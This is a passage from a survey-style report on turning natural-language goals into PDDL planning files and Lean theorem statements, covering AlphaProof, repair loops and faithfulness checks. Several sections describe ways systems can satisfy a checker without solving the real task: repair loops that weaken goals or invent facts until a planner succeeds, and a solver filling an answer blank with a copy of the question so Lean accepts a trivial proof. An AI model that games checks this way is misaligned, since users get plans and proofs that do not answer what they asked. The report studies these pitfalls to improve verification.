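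The wording of requests also matters. Rosa and colleagues point out that most benchmark descriptions are formal and already close to PDDL. People who are not writing for a benchmark leave more out.

### Requests that PDDL cannot express

Some requests cannot be faithfully expressed as a PDDL goal, at least with the action rules and objects available. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, studied this problem in video-game testing, where a planner works out how to bring a game into the situation a tester wants to examine. Their colleagues at Filuta AI wrote most of the 90 test requests, and more than half of the requests came from people with no experience of PDDL. The researchers judged that 45 of the 90 could not be expressed as PDDL goals.

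"Eliminate bot b1" is easy to translate into a formal goal. "Harvest 10000 resources within 20 minutes of gameplay" requires tracking time, but the goals in this study describe only the final situation. "Eliminate a bot with a shotgun" requires a record of which weapon did the damage. One tester wanted to check that a harvester automatically returns to base when attacked, which is a question about the game's behavior rather than a situation to reach. "Build an army of 5 tanks" was deliberately ambiguous, because several vehicles in the game could count as tanks.

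For many of these requests, PDDL can express a similar but weaker goal. "Have 10000 resources" leaves out the time limit, and "the bot is dead" leaves out the shotgun. A model that always tries to produce a goal is likely to choose the weaker one. The planner will then find a plan that meets it, perhaps by harvesting for an hour or by using a pistol.

The researchers' first prompts led to many false goals of this kind. They then added a list of reasons why a goal might be inexpressible and told the model to explain the problem when one applied instead of writing a goal. With the final prompt, six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic handled 92% to 96% of the requests correctly. Each model still wrote a goal for two to four of the 45 inexpressible requests, and these mistakes made up 18 of the six models' 33 errors. By subtraction, no model wrote a wrong goal for more than two of the 45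 expressible requests.

This is unusually direct evidence about goals because the model wrote only the goal, and a PDDL expert read every answer that didn't exactly match a reference when the request was expressible. For inexpressible requests, the researchers counted any refusal as correct without checking the explanation. A model could therefore score a point for refusing "Eliminate a bot with a shotgun" on the grounds that the game has no bots.

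Even the expressible half contains a doubtful case, "Collect 40000 resources as fast as possible." The prompt called for only a goal, which can require 40,000 resources but not speed. The speed requirement would be covered only if the planner searched for the quickest plan rather than accepting any plan that met the goal.

### Repairing a file until a planner can solve it

When a planner finds no plan, its error report can help a language model correct the PDDL file. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a repair loop that does this in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*. A validator and a planner test the file, the system turns their error messages into instructions, and the model makes a small edit. The loop stops when the planner finds a plan or after five rounds.

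In one example, a package has to travel by truck. The model lists the package, the truck and both places correctly but omits the road between them. The file parses, but the truck can't move. The planner's report points to the missing connection, the model adds it, and the planner finds a plan.

This works well when the description mentions the road and the model overlooked it. If there is no road, adding one still satisfies the planner, which has no access to the original description. The model could likewise make the five-block file solvable either by adding the missing fact, "b1 is on the table", or by deleting "b1 on b2" from the goal so that b1 never has to move. Jiang and colleagues tell the model to preserve the meaning of the task, but the loop stops after either repair.

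They also used the planner to prepare training data, which consisted of pairs of files, a correct one for the model to prefer and a damaged one to avoid. The damaged file had to be unsolvable or lead to a much worse plan. Deleting a condition from a goal usually shortens the plan or leaves it unchanged, so this filter would rarely select a file whose goal is too weak.

On 1,000 test problems from 13 domains, most of the improvement came from training rather than repair. Before training, the planner solved 9.7% of the files that parsed with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. That rose to 80.1% after a first round of training on correct files, and to 80.7% with full training and the repair loop. With OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the rate fell from 37.5% to 29.7% after the first round and ended at 37.6%. These figures measure whether the planner could solve the files, not whether the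 files were faithful to the original problems.

Rosa and colleagues found a case in which repairs led more files to pass the checks but fewer to match their reference files. In their loop, a file must parse, use the domain's terms correctly and produce a valid plan, and a second call to a language model, the critic, must judge that it matches the request. On 60 problems about depots, deliveries and satellites, repairs raised the share of GPT-4.1-mini's files that passed every check from 40.0% to 41.7%, while the share that matched the reference file fell from 66.7% to 56.7%. Some of the lost matches may have been harmless rewordings.

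### When the files do not match the world

Checking a plan relies on a model of the world, so planning has a source of error that pure mathematics lacks. If the model's starting facts or action rules are wrong, the plan can fail even when the goal is correct.

Suppose the five-block file wrongly puts b5 on the table and b3 at the top of the tower. The planner will leave out the first move and begin by lifting b3. That plan passes the check, but in the real room b5 is still on b3.

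A mistake in the action rules can do more damage, because it affects every task in the domain. The rule for stacking requires the lower block to have nothing on it. If an expert forgot that condition, the checker would accept the plan that GPT-4 wrote by itself, even though the plan is impossible with real blocks. Its fourth move puts b2 on b5 next to b3. The faulty rules would allow this, and all three goal conditions would hold after the sixth move.

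Developers can reduce this risk by choosing where each part comes from. In LLM+P, an expert supplies the action rules, but the starting facts come from the user's description. Liu and colleagues tried the system on a real robot that had to take a mustard bottle to the pantry and throw away an empty soup can. The planner used the distances between pieces of furniture, given in the description, to find a route with a total cost of 22, compared with 31 for GPT-4's own plan. If the file had contained a wrong distance, the robot might still have put both objects in the right place but taken a longer route.

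Balyo and colleagues read the starting facts directly from the game, and experts write the rules once, revising them only after a major change. The language model therefore can't get either wrong. The planner still assumes that nothing else changes the world, that every action has a predictable result, and that it has all the relevant facts. Those assumptions are more likely to hold in a paused game than in a kitchen with people in it.

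At the other extreme, a language model can write both the action rules and the task in PDDL. Tantakoun and colleagues conclude from their survey that action rules are harder to generate than individual tasks. In *PDDLCoder*, Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) had a model write both PDDL files from a description of the setting, the names of the actions and a specific task. The model could edit the files, check their grammar and run a planner, in any order, for up to 50 steps.

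One setting has colored rings on colored pegs, and a robot arm must move each ring to the peg of its own color. The description doesn't mention that a ring can't come off a peg while another ring is on top of it. People take this for granted, but language models often left it out of the rules, and the planner then pulled rings from the bottom of a stack. To catch such mistakes, the system calls the language model again to review the plan, giving it the original description but not the PDDL. Without this review, success on the ring tasks fell from 93.3% to 40%.

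Laule and colleagues ran each final plan in a simulator that the model could not access while it worked. A plan succeeded if every action was possible in the simulator and the final situation met the real goal. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the language model, PDDLCoder succeeded on 95 of 106 problems, or 89.6%. The same model solved 74.5% when it wrote plans directly, reasoning step by step. An earlier system that also generates both files reached 45.3%.

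In two of the 11 failures, the planner found no plan. In the other nine, it found a plan that met the goal in the model's own files but failed in the simulator. With Google's Gemma 4 31B, this happened to 31 of the 96 plans. A planner alone would have counted all of these plans as successes. A few of them may have failed because of a final step that converts each plan into the simulator's terms, which worked for 98.1% of the plans in a separate test.

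The simulator is a PDDL model of the setting, so the test compares the language model's rules with the benchmark's rules. It doesn't check whether either set describes real rings and pegs. Laule and colleagues make no claim that the generated files mean the same as the originals, since a plan can work even if they don't.

### What each measure shows about the goal

These studies measure success in several ways, which differ in how much they show about the goal. Two faulty versions of the five-block goal illustrate this. One leaves out "b4 on b1", as before, and the other leaves out "b3 on b5". In the second version, b3 still has to come off b4 and go somewhere, and the planner may happen to put it on b5. The original 12 actions are still a shortest plan for this version, so a faulty goal can lead to exactly the right result.

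| Measure | Goal without "b4 on b1" | Goal without "b3 on b5" |
|---|---|---|
| The file parses | Passes | Passes |
| A planner finds a plan | Passes | Passes |
| Share of facts in common with the correct file | 90% | 90% |
| The plan is close to the correct file's plan | Depends on how close it has to be | Passes if b3 lands on b5 |
| The plan works in a separate simulator | Fails | Passes if b3 lands on b5 |
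| The file is equivalent to the correct one | Fails | Fails |

Jiang and colleagues report the first four of these measures. The third, the share of facts in common, weights each starting fact and each goal condition equally. The correct five-block file has seven starting facts and three goal conditions, so omitting one condition lowers the score by 10%. In a file with 100 facts, it would lower the score by only 1%, although the robot might leave a third of the job undone.

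Comparing plans comes closer to what the user wants, because a plan shows what the goal leads to, but only for one starting situation and one run of the planner. If b3 started somewhere else, a planner given the goal without "b3 on b5" might leave it there. PDDLCoder's simulator has the same limitation, although it is the only one of these measures that also tests the action rules. These checks may be good enough for a user who needs one plan once, but someone who wants to reuse the goal needs the stricter test of equivalence.

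Checking for equivalence catches both faulty goals, but it requires a correct file to compare with, and there is none for a new request outside a benchmark. The remaining checks are those Rosa and colleagues used during repair, and they miss some errors even with a strong model. When the prompt had no example, all 59 of GPT-5.5's Planetarium files passed these checks, but four were not equivalent to the reference.

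The critic is the only one of those checks that compares the file with the request. To find out how reliable it was, Rosa and colleagues read 24 files that GPT-4.1-mini had checked as the critic. They judged 17 faithful and seven unfaithful. The critic had rejected eight of the faithful files and accepted three of the unfaithful ones.

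## AlphaProof: hand-written goals in the contest, machine-written goals in training

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof proves theorems in Lean. It trained on roughly one million problems that a language model had translated into Lean, but people translated the problems it had to solve at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A translation mistake matters far more in the contest than in training.

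### Learning from a million translated problems

AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero, the algorithm behind DeepMind's programs that taught themselves chess, shogi and Go. Lemmata's *AlphaProof and the IMO*, an essay drawing on a talk by DeepMind researcher Thomas Hubert, describes proving a theorem as a similar game. Each move is a step in a Lean proof, and the program wins if Lean accepts the finished proof. The language model rates the possible moves, and a tree search uses the ratings to look further ahead.

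Unlike a Go program, which can produce its own practice games by playing against itself, a prover needs theorems to prove, and people had written too few of them in Lean. DeepMind therefore trained a version of its Gemini model to translate problems from ordinary English into Lean. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024), Hubert told reporters that the model had translated 1 million problem statements.

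Google DeepMind describes the training as a loop, which ran for weeks before the contest:

1. The Gemini model translates a problem into a Lean statement.
2. AlphaProof searches for a proof of the statement or for a disproof, which is a proof that the statement is false.
3. Lean checks the result.
4. If Lean accepts it, training reinforces the language model with that proof, which helps AlphaProof solve harder problems.

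Suppose a translation leaves out the word "positive" and produces the false statement that n − 1 + 1 = n for every natural number n. AlphaProof can disprove it with n = 0, because Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, which makes 0 − 1 + 1 equal to 1. Lean accepts the disproof, and the model learns from correct reasoning. Training doesn't use the original exercise after step 1, so it doesn't matter that AlphaProof solved a different problem.

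Lemmata likewise concludes that unfaithful translations did not matter in training, because DeepMind just needed a lot of problems in Lean. This is an inference from the design, not an experimental result. It also has limits, because a valid exercise can still be a poor one. For example, a translation with conditions that nothing can satisfy is trivial to prove, so it is little preparation for a well-posed problem. Too many such statements would waste training time.

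### Practice during the contest

DeepMind also ran the training loop during the contest. AlphaProof generated variations of each problem, tried to prove them and learned from its successes until it found a full solution or the team stopped the search. According to Lemmata, what it learned from these variations applied only to that problem, so each problem had its own version of the model. Hubert suggested that this training was crucial.

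DeepMind's announcement gives no examples of variations, but Problem 1 of the contest shows what one might look like. It asks for all real numbers α such that, for every positive whole number n, the sum

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n. The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. An easier variation would allow only whole numbers α. No rounding is then necessary, and the sum is α · n(n + 1)/2. If α is even, this is always a multiple of n. If α is odd, it fails at n = 2, where the sum is 3α. The variation settles part of the original problem, and a model that has learned to prove it may do better on the rest, where α is not a whole number.

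A variation can be false or irrelevant without doing harm, just like a bad translation in the main training. Only a proof of the original Lean statement counts as a solution, so the original has to express the problem correctly.

### The 2024 Olympiad

People translated all six problems by hand. According to Lemmata, they did so because machine translation was too prone to error.

| Problem | Subject | Task | Result |
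|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | Find all real numbers with a property | AlphaProof solved it |
| 2 | Number theory | Find all pairs of whole numbers with a property | AlphaProof solved it |
| 3 | Combinatorics | Prove a statement | Unsolved |
| 4 | Geometry | Prove a statement | AlphaGeometry 2 solved it |
| 5 | Combinatorics | Find the smallest number of attempts | Unsolved |
| 6 | Algebra | Find the smallest possible bound | AlphaProof solved it |

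Each solution earned the full seven points, for a total of 28 out of 42. This score was at the top of the silver-medal range and one point short of gold, which 58 of the 609 human contestants won. Only five contestants solved Problem 6. But the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours each, while the systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days for the others. Hubert's team gave AlphaProof an extra day on Problem 3 because they thought it might be close to a partial result worth one point, but it did not succeed.

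Problem 5 was hard even to state in Lean, and according to Lemmata the translation took the team more than a day. A snail named Turbo has to cross a board with 2024 rows and 2023 columns from top to bottom. Each row except the first and last hides one monster, and no column contains more than one. Turbo discovers a monster only by running into it, and then has to start again from the top. The task is to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees Turbo can get across.

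A Lean statement has to define an attempt, what Turbo knows after each attempt, and a strategy, which turns that knowledge into the next attempt. It must then require a single strategy that works for every arrangement of the monsters. If the translator reversed the order and required only that every arrangement have some strategy that works, the answer would be one attempt instead of the correct three. Lean would accept the proof, because 2022 monsters in 2023 columns always leave one column free, and each arrangement therefore has a strategy that goes straight down that column.

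In a contest, the graders know the answer and would notice this mistake. Other mistakes would leave the answer unchanged. Problem 6 concerns functions f on the rational numbers such that, for all x and y, at least one of these equations holds:

f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y or f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y).

Contestants had to show that there is a number c such that f(r) + f(−r) takes at most c different values for each of these functions f, and to find the smallest such c, which is 2.

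DeepMind's Lean version requires the set of values to be finite and to have at most c members. The word "finite" is needed because the function that counts the members, "ncard", returns 0 for an infinite set. Without it, a function f that produced infinitely many values would count as producing none, and a proof would not have to rule it out. The smallest c would still be 2, so nobody could tell from the answer that the statement was too weak. Myers, in *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, advises against "ncard" for this reason and recommends a measure of size that also works for infinite sets.

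If a contest problem had been translated unfaithfully, a valid Lean proof would therefore not have solved the Olympiad problem. There is no sign that this happened in 2024, and the solved problems have had more scrutiny than most Lean statements. DeepMind had Lean experts on the project, and two prominent mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, graded the solutions.

Before the contest, Myers had also written his own Lean statements of all the non-geometry problems on the shortlist. He later contributed proofs of the three problems AlphaProof had solved, following the official solutions. In *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, the thread Wieser (2024) opened on the Lean community's forum to announce the results, Myers warned that formal statements without proofs have a significant chance of containing mistakes. Writing out a known solution in Lean often exposes these mistakes, because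 some step that works on paper fails in Lean.

AlphaProof's own proofs are less useful for this purpose. Its proof for Problem 2 begins with a pointless induction on the number 12 and completes the whole argument in the first case. Its proof for Problem 6 works through a long series of cases, and Lemmata reports having seen no human solution like it. Such odd proofs make it harder to notice if the system has proved something easier than the contest problem.

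### When the system fills in part of the goal

All three problems that AlphaProof solved require an answer as well as a proof. A theorem has to include the answer, so the translator must either supply it or leave a blank. Supplying it makes the problem easier than it was for the contestants, because finding the answer is often much of the work. The finished theorem for Problem 6 contains the number 2, which led some readers to suspect that DeepMind had given the system the answer.

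It had not. Wieser, a member of the DeepMind team, confirmed that Problem 1 had gone to the system roughly in this form, with a blank on the right:

`{α : ℝ | for every n > 0, n divides ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋} = _`

The left-hand side is the set of real numbers with the required property. Gemini suggested many possible answers, on the order of 100 per problem according to Hubert's slides, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one. For Problem 1, it could have ruled out "all integers" with α = 1 and n = 2, where the sum is 1 + 2 = 3, and "only 0" because α = 2 works. The correct answer, the even integers, has no such counterexample and can be proved.

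This method can fail if the correct answer isn't among the suggestions. Lemmata asked OpenAI's o4-mini-high for 300 likely answers to Problem 5, and the right one was missing.

A system that fills in the blank also completes the formal goal, and it could do so in a way that makes the goal trivial. On the forum, AaronHu (2024) started the discussion *The set of all even numbers* by asking where AlphaProof's answer had come from. The Lean expert Mario Carneiro pointed out there that the system could copy the left-hand side into the blank. The theorem would then be that a set equals itself, which Lean accepts with the one-word proof "rfl", short for reflexivity. Wieser replied by asking what stops a human contestant from doing the same.

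Myers illustrates the loophole with Fermat's Last Theorem. The task is to find the set of exponents n for which aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. The proper answer is {1, 2}, and proving it requires proving the theorem. A solver that copied the description of the set into the blank would again need only "rfl".

The copied answer is correct, so Lean can't reject it. It describes the same set as the other answer, which is what the theorem has to establish, but only the other answer tells the reader which exponents work. *Formal Conjectures*, a large collection of Lean problem statements led by Google DeepMind, leaves it to mathematicians, or to AI systems that can reason about mathematics, to judge whether an answer is informative. According to its documentation, this question is outside the collection's scope.

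A ban on copying the condition wouldn't solve the problem, because a system could reword it without answering the question. Myers suggested in the forum discussion that graders could require a fully simplified answer to Problems 2, 5 and 6, where the form of such an answer is clear. Problem 1 is harder to grade automatically because there are several reasonable ways to write "the even integers". Jason Rute, another participant, proposed showing a language model examples of good and bad answers and having it judge the new one. That would probably work in most cases, but the model making the final decision could be wrong.

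### An answer that changes the question

The blank can also affect the meaning of the rest of the statement. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) gives the example

`1 / 2 * 2 = ?`

On paper the answer is 1. In Lean it depends on the type of number. With rational numbers, 1 / 2 is one half, and doubling it gives 1. With natural numbers, Lean rounds division down, so 1 / 2 is 0, and doubling it gives 0. The symbols 1 and 2 can stand for either type, and Lean uses both sides of the equation to determine which. The type of number a solver puts in the blank therefore sets the type for the whole equation. Lean accepts both the natural number 0 and the rational number 1, although they answer different questions.

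The remedy is to fix the type of the answer before anyone supplies it:

`def foo.answer : ℚ := sorry`

`theorem foo : 1 / 2 * 2 = foo.answer := by sorry`

The first line creates a placeholder for the answer and declares it to be a rational number (ℚ). The second line states the theorem in terms of that placeholder. A solver must replace the first "sorry" with a value and the second with a proof. The only value that now works is 1. Putting the answer on its own line also lets a human reviewer see exactly what answer the solver gave.

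DeepMind needed a similar safeguard in 2024. Wieser explained that, without it, a solver could have filled the blank in Problem 1 with "Int", Lean's name for the type of whole numbers. Lean would then have compared two types instead of two sets of real numbers, and the resulting statement can be neither proved nor disproved. The two types have the same size, since the even integers can be paired one to one with all the integers, so size can't be used to prove that they are different. Lean's rules don't show that they are the same either.

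For yes-or-no questions, *Formal Conjectures* states the claim itself, without a placeholder, and a solver answers by proving or disproving it. An earlier version had a blank for "true" or "false" and a theorem that the blank was equivalent to the claim. A solver could in principle have filled the blank with the claim itself, a loophole that the new form closes.

### AlphaProof beside newer systems

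*Formal Conjectures* also reports how a slightly improved version of AlphaProof performed on 100 statements in 2026. Half are research results already proved on paper. Most of the others are simple tests of definitions, and a few come from textbooks or supporting theory. At the Olympiad, AlphaProof had practiced on variations of the problems, but here it had to find Lean proofs without that practice.

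The table gives the percentage of statements each system proved. "With Lean" means the system could use Lean while working on the proof.

| System | Without Lean | With Lean |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof, 1,000 simulations | – | 43.1 |
| AlphaProof, 16,000 simulations | – | 48.7 |
| Leanstral 1.5 | – | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.7 | 59 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 26.5 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.6 | 68 |

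Running sixteen times as many simulations, each a single pass through the tree of possible proof steps, raised AlphaProof's score by only 5.6 percentage points. Leanstral, a small open model from the French company Mistral AI, and the general-purpose Claude and GPT models all overtook AlphaProof once they could test their drafts in Lean and correct them.

The comparison isn't entirely even. AlphaProof is small for a language model, with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and its scores are averages over ten attempts. The other systems had a single run each with Lean, so a gap of a few points between those systems could be due to chance. The general models' lead over AlphaProof is mostly too large to be explained that way. In 2024, DeepMind had to train a special system on a million translated problems. Two years later, a general model with access to Lean could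 do better on this test, at least when AlphaProof couldn't practice on variations of the problems.

AlphaProof can also be part of a larger system. In a development version of AlphaProof Nexus, Gemini 3.1 Pro plans the proof and passes smaller steps to AlphaProof. This system proved 66% of the statements, compared with 22.2% for Gemini alone, without Lean. In initial runs on modest budgets, AlphaProof, Gemini and AlphaProof Nexus proved none of the 100 open problems in a companion set.

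All these systems started from Lean statements that human reviewers had approved, but a later audit found at least 14 of the 100 were unfaithful.

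## Experiments on translating mathematical statements into Lean

All 100 of those statements had compiled, including the unfaithful ones. A statement compiles if Lean can read it, find every name in its library and confirm that the parts fit together. Lean rejects a statement that calls a number continuous, for example, because only functions can be continuous. But it accepts any well-formed claim, even a false or trivial one. Several recent experiments have measured how many compiling statements are faithful and how well various methods detect the unfaithful ones.

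### Three versions of the extreme value theorem

*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) uses as its example the theorem from introductory analysis that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. On the number line, a compact set is a closed and bounded set, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with both endpoints. The paper gives three Lean versions of the theorem, all of which compile.

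The faithful version has a set K of real numbers, a function f and three conditions: `IsCompact K`, `K.Nonempty` and `ContinuousOn f K`. Its conclusion is

`∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x`

In words, there is a point x in K such that f(y) is at most f(x) for every y in K, so f reaches its maximum on K at x.

A second version leaves out `K.Nonempty`, which makes the statement too strong to be true. The empty set is compact and every function is continuous on it, but it has no point where a maximum could occur. The English sentence also omits the condition, because mathematicians take it for granted, so a word-for-word translation produces this error.

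The last version keeps all three conditions but swaps "there is" and "for every" in the conclusion:

`∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x`

Now x can depend on y, so choosing x = y always works, even for the function 1/x on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, where it has no maximum. The statement is too weak, and Lean will accept a one-line proof of it. Running a prover on all three versions would expose the false one but not the trivial one.

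### 227 textbook statements

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Eight AI systems translated 227 statements from four open university textbooks into Lean, with "sorry" in place of the proofs. Of these statements, 97 were in algebra, 63 in topology, 48 in real analysis and 19 in complex analysis.

The textbooks contain no Lean code, and one statement can have several faithful translations, so there was no answer key. Two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, graded each translation that compiled from 0 to 10 for faithfulness. The researchers accepted a translation if both grades were at least 9.

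The table gives percentages of the statements. The last column is the part of the gap that later reviewers attributed to real translation errors.

| System | Compiled | Accepted | Gap | Real errors in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with tools | 87.2 | 57.7 | 29.5 | 23.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 28.6 | 27.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.8 | 19.8 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| StepFun-Formalizer | 20.3 | 13.8 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
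| Kimina-Autoformalizer | 33.6 | 12.4 | 21.2 | 20.3 |
| Herald | 21.6 | 10.1 | 11.5 | 10.1 |
| Goedel-Prover | 20.7 | 6.2 | 14.5 | 14.1 |
| Kimina-Prover | 11.1 | 4.6 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Ranking these systems by compile rate alone would put some in the wrong order. Kimina-Autoformalizer, a model trained specifically for translation, produced more statements that compiled than Gemini-2.5-Pro did, but fewer than half as many that were accepted.

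For the system with tools, three human reviewers read all 67 translations that had compiled but failed the grading. By majority, they judged 54 unfaithful (23.8 of the 29.5 points) and 13 faithful. For the other seven systems, two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, reviewed the rejected translations instead of people. On 69 translations that people had already labeled, this procedure found 47 of the 57 errors, so the last column may be somewhat low for those seven systems.

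One of the confirmed errors is in the translation of an exercise to prove that a non-empty set G of real n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. In the original exercise, "closed under inverses" implies that every matrix in G is invertible. Mathlib, however, defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition of the Lean version without containing the identity. Gemini gave this translation a score of 10 and GPT-5.2 gave it 6, while the human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

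In another case, the textbook gives two conditions that together guarantee that a complex function g has a logarithm. One is that g is never zero. The other restricts what g does to closed loops, but the Lean version never refers to the loop, so the condition always holds. The Lean version therefore claims that any function without zeros has a logarithm, which is false for g(z) = z on the plane without the point 0.

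### How compiler errors widen the gap

The system with tools could ask Herald for a draft, search Mathlib, and run Lean to read its error messages. Zhang and colleagues tested every combination of the three tools. With no tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 compiling statements, of which 45 were accepted. With only Lean's error messages, it produced 203, of which 127 were accepted. Access to the error messages nearly tripled the number of accepted statements, but also raised the number that compiled but failed the grading from 9 to 76.

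Some of the edits that remove an error also change the meaning, as happens when a model repairs PDDL files until a planner can solve them. The system's instructions included a faithfulness check before finishing, but nothing enforced it. Adding the search tool reduced failures from 76 to 57, perhaps because the model had to guess less about what Mathlib contains.

When the model had access to error messages, 82.9% of the statements it finished in one or two steps were accepted, compared with 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24 steps. Harder statements take longer, so the extra steps may not be the cause of the lower acceptance rate, but a user could still treat a long run as a warning sign and read its results first.

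### Graduate-level mathematics

Undergraduate textbooks mostly use concepts that Mathlib already defines. For more advanced material, a translator may have to write the definitions too, and a wrong definition affects every theorem that uses it. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) collects about 52,000 definitions, theorems, exercises, examples and proofs from 103 graduate textbooks and records which earlier concepts each item depends on.

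ReForm 8B, a small model trained for translation, did best on statements. About 19% of its translations compiled, and 9.8% compiled and were judged faithful. On definitions, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b did best, with 28.5% compiling and 16.7% correct. For about 700 items that depend on the longest chains of earlier concepts, the best result was 2.6%.

Much of the difficulty is in producing Lean that compiles, but many translations that compile still don't match the original statement. A version of Kimina's translator produced Lean that compiled for 27.3% of the statements and was correct for only 2.3%. The best prompted systems scored slightly lower when given the preceding passage from the textbook, even though that passage often explains the notation.

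These figures are rough because a model, CriticLean, graded the translations. On 200 translations that Patel and colleagues labeled by hand, CriticLean agreed with the human label for 75% of statements and 80% of definitions. The translators they tested were all small or open models, much weaker than the strongest systems of late 2026.

### Catching damaged statements

Mohammad and Sheikh compared several ways to detect unfaithful Lean statements. They started with correct pairs of English and Lean statements and damaged some of the Lean versions by fixed rules, such as swapping quantifiers or dropping a condition. This gave them 1,200 damaged statements and 932 faithful ones. They set most of the methods to raise a false alarm on about 3% of the faithful statements; the compile check raised one on 2%.

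| Method | Damaged statements caught |
|---|---|
| Check whether the statement compiles | 11.4% |
| Compare its text with a reference version | 30.1% |
| Try to prove it | 41.2% |
| Translate it back into English and compare | 58.9% |
| Ask a language model whether it is faithful | 63.3% |
| Test what follows from it | 89.6% |

The paper's abstract attributes the 41.2% to compiling, but its results table attributes it to proving. Damaging statements by rule makes it certain which ones are wrong, but these errors may not resemble those that models make, so the ranking matters more than the exact percentages.

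### Comparison with a reference

If a correct Lean version already exists, a program can compare the new one with it. Comparing the text works poorly because faithful versions can look very different. A method called BEq uses Lean to try to prove each statement from the other within a limited search. It also checks that each proof uses the statement it starts from. Otherwise the faithful and the swapped versions of the extreme value theorem would count as equivalent, since Lean can prove each one separately.

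Zhang and colleagues tested BEq on 183 pairs of accepted translations, with expert-confirmed versions as references. It proved 113 pairs equivalent, including all 46 pairs written in essentially the same way but only 67 of the 137 written differently. The search ended without a proof for the other 70 pairs, which may still be equivalent. A successful comparison is therefore strong evidence that a translation is faithful, but a failed one is weak evidence of an error.

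The reference translation can also be wrong. ProofNet, a widely used test set, pairs textbook exercises with expert-approved Lean versions. One exercise comes from a linear algebra book that states early on that F stands for either the real or the complex numbers, but ProofNet's version covered only the complex numbers. Until experts corrected it, a translator that handled both cases would have failed the comparison. As with PDDL, there is usually no reference outside a test set.

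### Model judges

A language model can compare the English and Lean versions without a reference. This catches swapped quantifiers, missing conditions and wrong number types when they are visible in the text. It is less dependable when the error comes from how Mathlib defines a term, as with the matrix inverse.

Zhang and colleagues also tested their two judges on translations by Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic. Aristotle translated 59 of 60 randomly chosen statements. The judges' verdict matched the majority of three human reviewers in 54 cases. LeanScorer, an earlier grading method that combines a model's scores for parts of a statement, matched the majority in 45 cases. Any two of the human reviewers agreed with each other on 76% to 91% of the cases.

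A judge can reach the correct verdict on a statement without finding everything wrong with it. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) had four experts examine 460 pairs of statements in more detail. The experts linked phrases of the English text to the matching pieces of Lean code and marked each of the 4,982 links as faithful or not. In the linear algebra exercise, for instance, the faulty link joins the book's sentence about F to the code that fixes the complex numbers.

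GPT-6 Astra did best at finding faulty links. The verdicts implied by its links were right 93.1% of the time, averaged over faithful and unfaithful statements. But it found every defect in only 34.3% of the unfaithful statements, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more defects. Most misses happened because it didn't link the relevant phrases at all, rather than because it misjudged a link. Someone who fixes only the defect the model reports may well leave another in place.

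Feng and colleagues also removed the surrounding text from 146 items. For 85 of them, the remaining material could support either verdict, so the correct response was that the question could not be decided. Astra gave that response 28.2% of the time. When the researchers supplied the missing text in two versions, one that made the translation faithful and one that made it unfaithful, Astra classified both correctly in 96.9% of cases. It could apply a convention when it was stated, but usually failed to detect that one was missing.

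### When the judge and the translator make the same mistake

A model that misunderstands a sentence while translating it may misunderstand it the same way while judging the translation. In Dai and colleagues' example about the last drop in a list, a vote among the model's own answers would have picked a wrong specification.

Their remedy is to make the model write each specification twice, in two small formal languages built from pieces of its earlier attempts. The languages group those pieces differently, so the model can't reuse the structure of one answer in the other. The system accepts a specification only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. Compared with the best of three simpler methods, including voting, this increased the proportion of accepted specifications that were correct by 12.0% on one set of programming tasks and 42.9% on another. Gains of that size suggest that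 a model often repeats the same mistakes when it checks itself by answering again.

The human audits suggest a smaller problem for graded Lean translations. GPT-5.2 both wrote and judged the translations of the system with tools, so mistakes it made in both roles should have appeared as unfaithful statements with high grades. An expert read a random sample of 70 translations that both judges had accepted and found 67 faithful. For Aristotle, the human majority agreed with 44 of 46 acceptances. The judges' rejections were less reliable. The human majority confirmed only 81% of them for the system with tools and four of seven for Aristotle.

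Using Gemini as a second judge from another company contributed little to this result, because it accepted 98.7% of the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted across all systems. The high pass mark probably mattered more. MechGeo's more lenient grader accepted 14 false geometry statements.

The audits also have limits. A sample of 70 is compatible with a true rate as low as 88%, and human readers can make the same mistake as a model. One of Aristotle's accepted translations used Mathlib's `HasSum` for a series that is only assumed to converge in the textbook. For real numbers, `HasSum` requires the stronger condition that the sum is the same in any order. Both judges and two of the three human reviewers missed this, and only a later check in Lean revealed it.

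Giving the judge the relevant library definitions didn't help. One or both judges had rejected 16 translations that people considered faithful. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to grade these again, it accepted the same eight with and without the definitions.

### Translation back and forth

Another method is to translate the formal statement back into English and compare it with the original. Readers who don't know Lean can help with the comparison. But the model that translates it back may hide an error by describing what the author probably meant, and small differences in wording can look like differences in meaning.

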